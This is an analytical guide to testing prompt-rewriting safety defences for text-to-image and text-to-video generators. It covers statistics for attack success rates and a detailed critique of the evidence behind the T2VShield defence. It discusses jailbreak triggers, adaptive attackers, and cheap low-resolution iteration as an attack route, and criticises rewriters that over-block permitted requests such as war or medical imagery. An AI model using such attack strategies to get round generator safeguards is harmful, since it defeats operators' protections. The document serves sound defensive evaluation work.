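
Ordinary captions about dogs and kitchens are a weak test of benign damage, because a rewriter has no reason to change them. The permitted prompts most at risk resemble forbidden ones:

| Area | Permitted request | Damage to look for |
|---|---|---|
| War reporting | Bandaged soldiers in a field hospital | The patients disappear |
| Medical images | A textbook diagram of a surgical wound | The wound disappears |
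| Political satire | A cartoon of a head of state asleep at a summit | An invented person replaces the leader |

*Illustrative requests, which some operators would forbid.*

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,600 prompts that look harmful but are benign, in nine categories that include violence, sexual content and self-harm. In its tests, generators that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Rewriting benign prompts to reduce refusals often changed their meaning.

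*OVERT* needs adapting to test rewriters, because Cheng and colleagues count refusals, and a rewriter that turned the field hospital into an empty meadow would not register as a refusal. Testers should generate images with and without the rewriter, using the same random noise, and ask people who don't know which is which whether each image meets the request. They also have to write their own satire prompts, because *OVERT* has no political category. A language model did most of the safety labelling. In a human audit, over 92% of the prompts it labelled benign in each category were benign, so a rewriter may be right to change a few of them.

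Testers should report damage to boundary prompts separately from damage to ordinary ones. If a rewriter damages 1% of 900 ordinary prompts and 40% of 100 boundary prompts, the combined rate is only 4.9%, which hides a serious problem for a newspaper or a medical school.

### How many prompts a test needs

If a rewriter stops all 20 attack prompts in a test, the measured ASR is 0%, but the true rate could easily be higher. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The method here is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which sets the upper limit at the rate where so few failures would have only a 2.5% chance. With no failures in 20:

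(1 − p)^20 = 0.025, so p = 16.8%

If a rewriter has no failures in 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in six. With 3 failures in 20, the measured rate is 15% and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 37.9%. These two results barely distinguish two rewriters. If both were equally good and 3 of the 40 trials failed, all three failures would come from the same rewriter about 23% of the time by chance.

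The same method applies to the adaptive test of SafeGuider, in which adaptation raised successes from 1 to 4 out of 218. The intervals, roughly 0.01% to 2.5% and 0.5% to 4.6%, overlap considerably.

Often a tester only wants to show that the rate is below some limit. A one-sided test then puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. To show a rate below 5% with no failures, the tester needs enough prompts that a system failing 5% of the time would pass with a probability below 5%:

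0.95^n < 0.05, so n = 59

Failures raise the number required:

| Failures in the test | Prompts needed to show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

Testers should choose the number of prompts in advance, because adding more after each failure until the result looks good makes the stated confidence level wrong. They should also plan for some failures, since a rewriter with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 prompts without one.

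More prompts are necessary if a tester wants 95% confidence that the limits for four categories all hold jointly. Dividing the 5% risk equally gives 1.25% per category, and 0.95^n < 0.0125 requires 86 prompts in each, or 344 altogether. (For a single all-or-nothing claim, made only if every category passes, 59 each is enough. The larger number lets the tester also report the categories that pass when others fail.)

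An imperfect judge further increases the number of prompts needed. If a system's true rate of unsafe images is 5% and the judge catches a share h of them, only 5% × h of prompts produce a correctly flagged image. GPT-4o catches 86.4%, which raises the requirement for one category from 59 prompts to 68, and the Multihead Detector catches 53.5%, which raises it to 111.

Five images from each of 20 prompts aren't 100 independent trials, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs on the same prompts, which measure how much DiSCO's results vary with random noise but not how much they would vary with different prompts. For example, before DiSCO was added, the RECE defence let through 3 of 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts (3.2%), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 9%.

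### Why the arithmetic doesn't cover unseen attacks

All these calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the claim is about. An operator can come close to this for ordinary use by sampling from its own logs. A tester can also sample from a published attack set, but the limit then applies only to prompts of that kind. If 59 randomly chosen MMA prompts all fail against a rewriter, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of MMA prompts would succeed if each were tried once. That limit does not cover requests hidden in displayed text.

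Testers can't draw a random sample of attacks that don't exist yet, and an adaptive attacker picks the prompts most likely to work. Testing 5,900 MMA prompts instead of 59 would narrow the interval for MMA, but the interval would still apply only to MMA. Once the interval for one attack type is reasonably narrow, a tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more by testing another type than by adding prompts to the first.

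## Worked example: checking the T2VShield claim

In April 2025, Liang and colleagues claimed that T2VShield, which rewrites prompts and then checks the finished video, works against sexual, violent and political content and against adversarial triggers. There is fairly good evidence that it reduces unsafe output on fixed prompts, but little evidence that it works against political content and almost none that it works against triggers.

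### Later versions and outside tests

The first step in checking a published claim is to look for a newer version of the paper, since the figures may have changed. The latest version of the T2VShield paper appears to be from 26 April 2025. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still cited it as a preprint in August 2026.

SafeCA is a rival defence that works inside the generator, damping unusual activity in the layers that connect words to the picture. When its developers ran T2VShield for comparison, T2VShield did noticeably worse than in the 2025 tests.

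| Test | No defence, 2025 | T2VShield, 2025 | No defence, 2026 | T2VShield, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 52.9% | 17.2% | 52.3% | 29.5% |
| CogVideo models | 55.6% | 22.4% | 62.1% | 34.3% |
| SafeWatch prompts | 47.8% and 49.2% | 12.3% and 16.8% | 28.3% | 15.0% |

*Attack success rates (ASRs). The 2025 SafeWatch figures are for CogVideoX and Open-Sora respectively.*

On the two generators, T2VShield cut ASR by 60% to 67% in 2025 but by only about 45% in 2026. On the SafeWatch prompts in 2026, simple keyword blocking left an ASR of 19.3%, so T2VShield did not do much better than keyword blocking.

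The 2026 results aren't independent, because three of SafeCA's six authors also worked on T2VShield, including the lead author. They were also promoting a new method, so they had less reason to get the best results from T2VShield.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), a separate team, present their own rewriter for video generators in *TrajShield*. They discuss T2VShield but don't test it, and they criticise it for overlooking harm that develops over time. For example, a prompt about two men arguing may contain nothing unsafe, but the generator may continue the scene into a fight. This is a reasonable concern about T2VShield's rewriter, though its output check might still catch the fight. No unconnected team seems to have published a test of T2VShield.

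### Results on fixed prompts

The main test set has 280 prompts, 20 from each of the 14 categories in T2VSafetyBench, a safety benchmark for video generators. GPT-4o judged the videos, and people also labelled them in most of the tests.

| Generator | No defence | Keyword blocking | T2VShield | T2VShield, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 52.9% | 42.1% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| CogVideoX | 55.6% | 44.1% | 22.4% | Not given |
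| Kling | 75.5% | 56.6% | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Pika | 31.3% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 14.2% |
| Luma | 28.7% | 21.5% | 14.2% | 14.9% |

T2VShield did much better than keyword blocking on all five generators. The human labels closely match GPT-4o's, and the usual version of the defence doesn't use GPT-4o, so the low rates don't come from a system grading itself. Three of the generators (Kling, Pika and Luma) are commercial products, which supports the claim that T2VShield needs no access to a generator's internals.

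Liang and colleagues report that ASR fell by an average of about 33 percentage points on the commercial generators. Most of that comes from Kling, where it fell by 66.4 points, compared with 16.6 on Pika and 14.5 on Luma. They don't specify which prompts they used for these three, so it isn't clear whether the commercial and open generators were tested on the same prompts.

T2VSafetyBench wasn't a held-out test either. Liang and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on 280 of its prompts and used the results to decide what T2VShield should contain. They also used the benchmark to compare versions of the defence. The 17.2% was therefore measured on a kind of prompt the designers already knew well.

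### How much the rewriter contributes

An ablation study removes or adds parts of a system to measure what each one does. Liang and colleagues started with LLaVA, their usual language model, as a plain prompt rewriter on Open-Sora, then added the other parts one at a time.

| Version | ASR | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (from the main test) | 52.9% | |
| Plain rewriting | 51.1% | −1.8 |
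| Structured reasoning added | 44.7% | −6.4 |
| Retrieved examples added | 29.7% | −15.0 |
| Output checks added | 22.4% | −7.3 |

Plain rewriting had almost no effect. The retrieved examples gave the largest gain, about half of the total. However, the study did not test the examples without structured reasoning, so they might do less on their own.

The complete rewriter, without output checks, let through 29.7% of attacks. This is the figure to use when comparing T2VShield's rewriting with another rewriter, because the lower figures also include the effect of blocking finished videos. The output checks removed only about a quarter of the remaining unsafe videos. When Liang and colleagues added the same checks to the plain rewriter, ASR fell by about a sixth, from 51.1% to 42.2%.

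The ablation may also help explain the weaker results from 2026. In its main comparison, *SafeCA* gives T2VShield an ASR of 29.73% and a GPT-4o harm score of 28.17, almost the same as the ablation's 29.7% and 28.1 for the rewriter without output checks. *SafeCA* may have tested that version or reused the old figures, although it describes T2VShield as having both parts and reports a different human-labelled rate. If it left out the output checks, its results are weak evidence of how the full system performs.

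The results also depend on which language model rewrites the prompts. The attack success rate was 33.6% with Qwen, a model of about 2 billion parameters, and between 17.8% and 19.3% with GPT-4o and DeepSeek. An operator who used a more recent model might well get better results than those with LLaVA, but would have to measure them. GPT-4o was also the safety judge, so testers should use a different judge when GPT-4o does the rewriting.

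### When an attack has no close example

T2VShield retrieves its examples from a pool of 717 harmful and 143 clean items, and a new kind of attack may have no close match there.

Without any examples, ASR was 44.7%. That is a reasonable first guess for attacks whose retrieved examples are no help, though misleading examples could make it worse. The 29.7% average might hide a large difference of this kind. Suppose half of the 280 prompts had no useful example and succeeded 44.7% of the time. The other half would then have succeeded only 14.7% of the time, since the average of the two is 29.7%. (The even split is invented.)

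It's also possible that the examples help in a more general way, by showing the language model what a good rewrite looks like. In that case a close match would matter less, and T2VShield should cope better with new attacks. Three tests would help to distinguish these explanations:

- Group the existing prompts by their similarity to the nearest harmful item, and report ASR for each group.
- Remove the closest items from the pool and run the same prompts again.
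- Give the rewriter randomly chosen examples instead of retrieved ones.

If random examples worked nearly as well, the rewriter would depend much less on what is in the pool.

Liang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples, but all three used the full pool. Choosing by similarity alone gave an ASR of 31.4%. Using links between harmful items reduced it to 28.2%, and adding linked clean items reduced it to 26.3%. The similarity method was a weak baseline because its clean example was the item least similar to the prompt. It still accounted for most of the improvement over having no examples, so the network of links seems to add fairly little.

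### Evidence for each part of the claim

The sentence listing sexual, violent and political content and adversarial triggers is in the paper's supplement, where it summarises eight pairs of videos.

| Without T2VShield | With T2VShield | Closest part of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A nude woman on a bed | A woman on a bed with an electric fan | Sexual |
| A woman pointing a vacuum cleaner nozzle at her mouth | A woman cleaning the floor | Sexual, by suggestion |
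| A sorcerer strangling a cat | A witch stroking a cat | Violent |
| Inhuman figures in hell | A man on a street at night | Horror, which the claim doesn't list |
| A frightening clown | A friendly clown waving | Horror |
| A walking monster | A man in a robe on a beach | Horror |
| The World Trade Center giving off smoke | An ordinary building | Political |
| A screen showing illegible text | A screen showing ordinary text and images | Adversarial trigger |

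The developers selected these illustrations, which can therefore show that T2VShield sometimes works but not how often. The main test set provides better evidence for some parts of the claim than for others.

**Sexual and violent content.** T2VSafetyBench has separate categories for pornography, borderline pornography, violence and gore, so about 40 of the 280 prompts were sexual and 40 violent. Liang and colleagues chart the results by category and report that T2VShield reduced ASR in all 14. With only 20 prompts per category, a measured ASR of 15% would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%.

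Liang and colleagues say the chart covers T2VSafetyBench, but that is also somewhat doubtful. The averages they give for the chart are identical to their SafeWatch results, and they discuss attacks related to children, which aren't among the 14 categories Zou and colleagues list for the benchmark. If the chart shows the 50 SafeWatch prompts divided into 14 groups, each group has only three or four prompts.

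**Political content** has the most obvious design gap of the four items in the claim. The model must choose one risk label from those in the rewriting template: violence, self-harm, hate, sexual, illicit, dangerous act, transformation and none. There is no political label, and the self-check doesn't mention politics either. A prompt for a real official in an invented scandal, with no violence or sex, could easily get the label "none". The World Trade Center example doesn't settle whether the defence recognises political content, because the model could have treated the smoke as a sign of violence.

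Liang and colleagues also excluded some highly sensitive prompts for ethical and legal reasons, including ones about specific political figures. They suggest this may have made their results slightly conservative. The exclusion could easily have had the opposite effect, because the excluded prompts are the ones where a rewriter has to know who someone is and what an operator allows. They don't explain how the exclusion fits with taking 20 prompts from every category in the benchmark, one of which is public figures.

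**Adversarial triggers.** The screen of illegible text is the closest of the eight examples to a trigger, but it isn't clearly one. The text appeared in the video, not the prompt, and wasn't harmful in itself. Liang and colleagues say only that they suspected malicious content injection. Video generators often draw text badly, so the illegible text may have been an ordinary mistake.

T2VSafetyBench includes prompts from jailbreak attacks, alongside real-world prompts and ones written by language models. Some of the 280 prompts may therefore have contained triggers, but the results aren't divided by attack type. Paraphrasing often removes triggers, so T2VShield may well do better on them than on other attacks, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

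*SafeCA* reports results for its own defence on the benchmark prompts and against four named attacks. One of the four is T2V-OptJail, an attack optimised for video generators and co-developed by T2VShield's two joint lead authors. The same attacks could be used to test T2VShield, but the paper gives no results for it against them.

*TrajShield* comes closer to the kind of test needed to check the claim. Zou and colleagues used 50 plain requests from each of the 14 categories on six generators, and published every rate. On Sora 2, their rewriter reduced ASR from 96% to 18% for pornography, from 92% to 16% for violence and from 88% to 20% for political content. They also tested four attack methods, but averaged those results over all the categories, so readers can't find, say, the rate for political content under one attack.

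On Kling, ASR for political content was 16% when GPT-4o rewrote the prompts and 30% when Gemini 3 Flash did (8 and 15 failures out of 50). Some of the gap may be chance, but it is a good reason to test political prompts again whenever the rewriting model changes.

### The SafeWatch test

Liang and colleagues present their second test as evidence that T2VShield generalises to real-world harmful prompts. It uses 50 descriptions from SafeWatch, a dataset of more than 2 million videos. The retrieval pool also comes from SafeWatch, and they don't say whether they excluded the test descriptions from it.

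If a test prompt were also in the pool, the program would retrieve that prompt as an example of harmful content, which would make rewriting much easier. Overlap is unlikely if both samples were drawn at random from the whole dataset, since the expected number of shared items would be 50 × 717 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 0.02. But the researchers may have used a much smaller part of SafeWatch, and near-duplicates would cause a similar problem. They could publish the lists of items so that readers can check for both.

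Even with no overlap, the test prompts and the examples come from the same source, and probably share a style of description and a set of harm categories. The result is therefore evidence that the defence generalises to new prompts of the same kind as the examples. A stronger test would take its prompts from a different source.

The SafeWatch prompts also seem easier to defend against, judging by the keyword-blocking results on CogVideoX. Liang and colleagues themselves warn that some defences may succeed trivially because SafeWatch wasn't designed for jailbreaks.

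### An attacker who revises prompts

None of the reported tests includes the attacker from the paper's threat model, who watches the videos and keeps refining the prompt, so there are no results for T2VShield against an adaptive attacker.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that an adaptive attack could take fairly little computing. Liang and colleagues varied the video resolution from 144 to 480 and found that ASR with T2VShield stayed between 16.8% and 17.7%. They point out that attackers could use low-resolution videos, which take much less time to generate, to improve their prompts quickly, but they didn't try this. Testers could also run an adaptive test at low resolution and confirm the successful prompts at full resolution.

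### Permitted requests

Liang and colleagues tested whether T2VShield harms ordinary use by running 300 everyday captions through Open-Sora with and without it. The videos matched their captions about equally well (CLIP similarity was 0.163 with T2VShield and 0.158 without), and the standard measure of distance from real video barely changed.

This is encouraging, but the similarity score may not be sensitive enough to show damage. Without a defence, CogVideoX scored 0.299 on captions from the same dataset, nearly twice Open-Sora's score. If unrelated captions and videos would also score around 0.15 on Open-Sora, the score could hardly have fallen. The captions also didn't come close to violating any policy.

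A more practical omission is that Liang and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 ordinary requests T2VShield refused. The output check examines segments of three different lengths and rejects the whole video if it finds a problem in any of them, so it has many chances to reject a harmless video by mistake. They also don't say how many attacks ended in a refusal and how many in a safe video, a difference users would notice.

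The eight examples suggest that T2VShield sometimes removes more than it needs to. Many operators would allow a monster or a frightening clown, and the man in a robe on a beach who replaced the monster is a poor match for the request. A user could legitimately request the smoking towers for a history documentary.

In a multiple-choice test, more than 30 people per group matched videos to sounds. Their accuracy fell from 81.2% without T2VShield to 50.1% with it. Liang and colleagues count the fall as a success because the video no longer fitted the sound chosen for the harmful scene. But accuracy would also fall if the rewriter had removed the permitted parts of the scene, so the test doesn't show whether it kept them.

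### Conflicting figures

The paper contradicts itself in several places, and some of the differences are large enough to affect how a reader should use the results.

| Subject | In one place | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Full system on Open-Sora | 17.2% in the main results | 22.4% in the ablation |
| Rewriter with examples and no output checks | 29.7% in the ablation | 26.3% in the comparison of retrieval methods |
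| CogVideoX with no defence | 55.6% in the preliminary experiments | 44.1% in the discussion of running time |
| DeepSeek as the rewriter | 17.8% | 19.3% |
| Commercial generators tested | Sora, Kling and Pika in the list of contributions | Kling, Luma and Pika in the results |

The 17.2% is probably the right figure for Open-Sora, because the resolution experiment gives similar rates and that experiment's undefended results match Open-Sora's. The ablation's 22.4% matches the full system's ASR on CogVideoX, so the ablation may have used that generator and been mislabelled. If so, plain rewriting reduced ASR by 4.5 percentage points instead of 1.8. T2VShield cuts ASR by more than half on either figure.

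The conflict over retrieval matters more for anyone deciding which parts to build. Adding clean examples improved ASR by only 1.9 points, which is too small to rely on when the two figures for what seems to be the same version differ by 3.4 points.

Some percentages also don't fit the number of prompts. With 50 prompts and one video each, every ASR would be a multiple of 2%, but the SafeWatch results include 12.3%. Liang and colleagues may have averaged over several videos or several judgements per prompt. They would need to publish the counts before anyone can calculate a proper confidence interval.

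### Claims, evidence and missing tests

| Claim | Evidence so far | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| T2VShield reduces unsafe output on fixed prompts | Lower ASR on five generators, with human labels for four | A repeat by an unconnected team, with counts published |
| It handles sexual and violent content | About 40 prompts for each, and a chart whose source is in doubt | Separate rates on larger samples, and a version designed without each category |
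| It handles political content | At most a few dozen prompts, with some political figures excluded | Real people and invented events, judged against a written policy |
| It handles adversarial triggers | One unclear example, and an unknown number of prompts in the main set | Triggers in every content category, with plain paraphrasing as a control |
| It generalises to real-world prompts | 50 prompts from the dataset that supplied the retrieval pool | Prompts from another source, with duplicates removed |
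| Retrieved examples make rewriting more reliable | A fall from 44.7% to 29.7% with the full pool | The same prompts with close examples removed, and with random examples |
| It works on any generator | Two open generators and three commercial ones, with the commercial prompt set unspecified | One prompt set on every generator, including current versions |
| It preserves ordinary use | Similar quality scores on 300 everyday captions | Refusal rates, and permitted prompts close to the policy's boundary |
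| It resists the attacker in its threat model | None, because every test used fixed prompts | An adaptive attack with stated knowledge, feedback and number of attempts |
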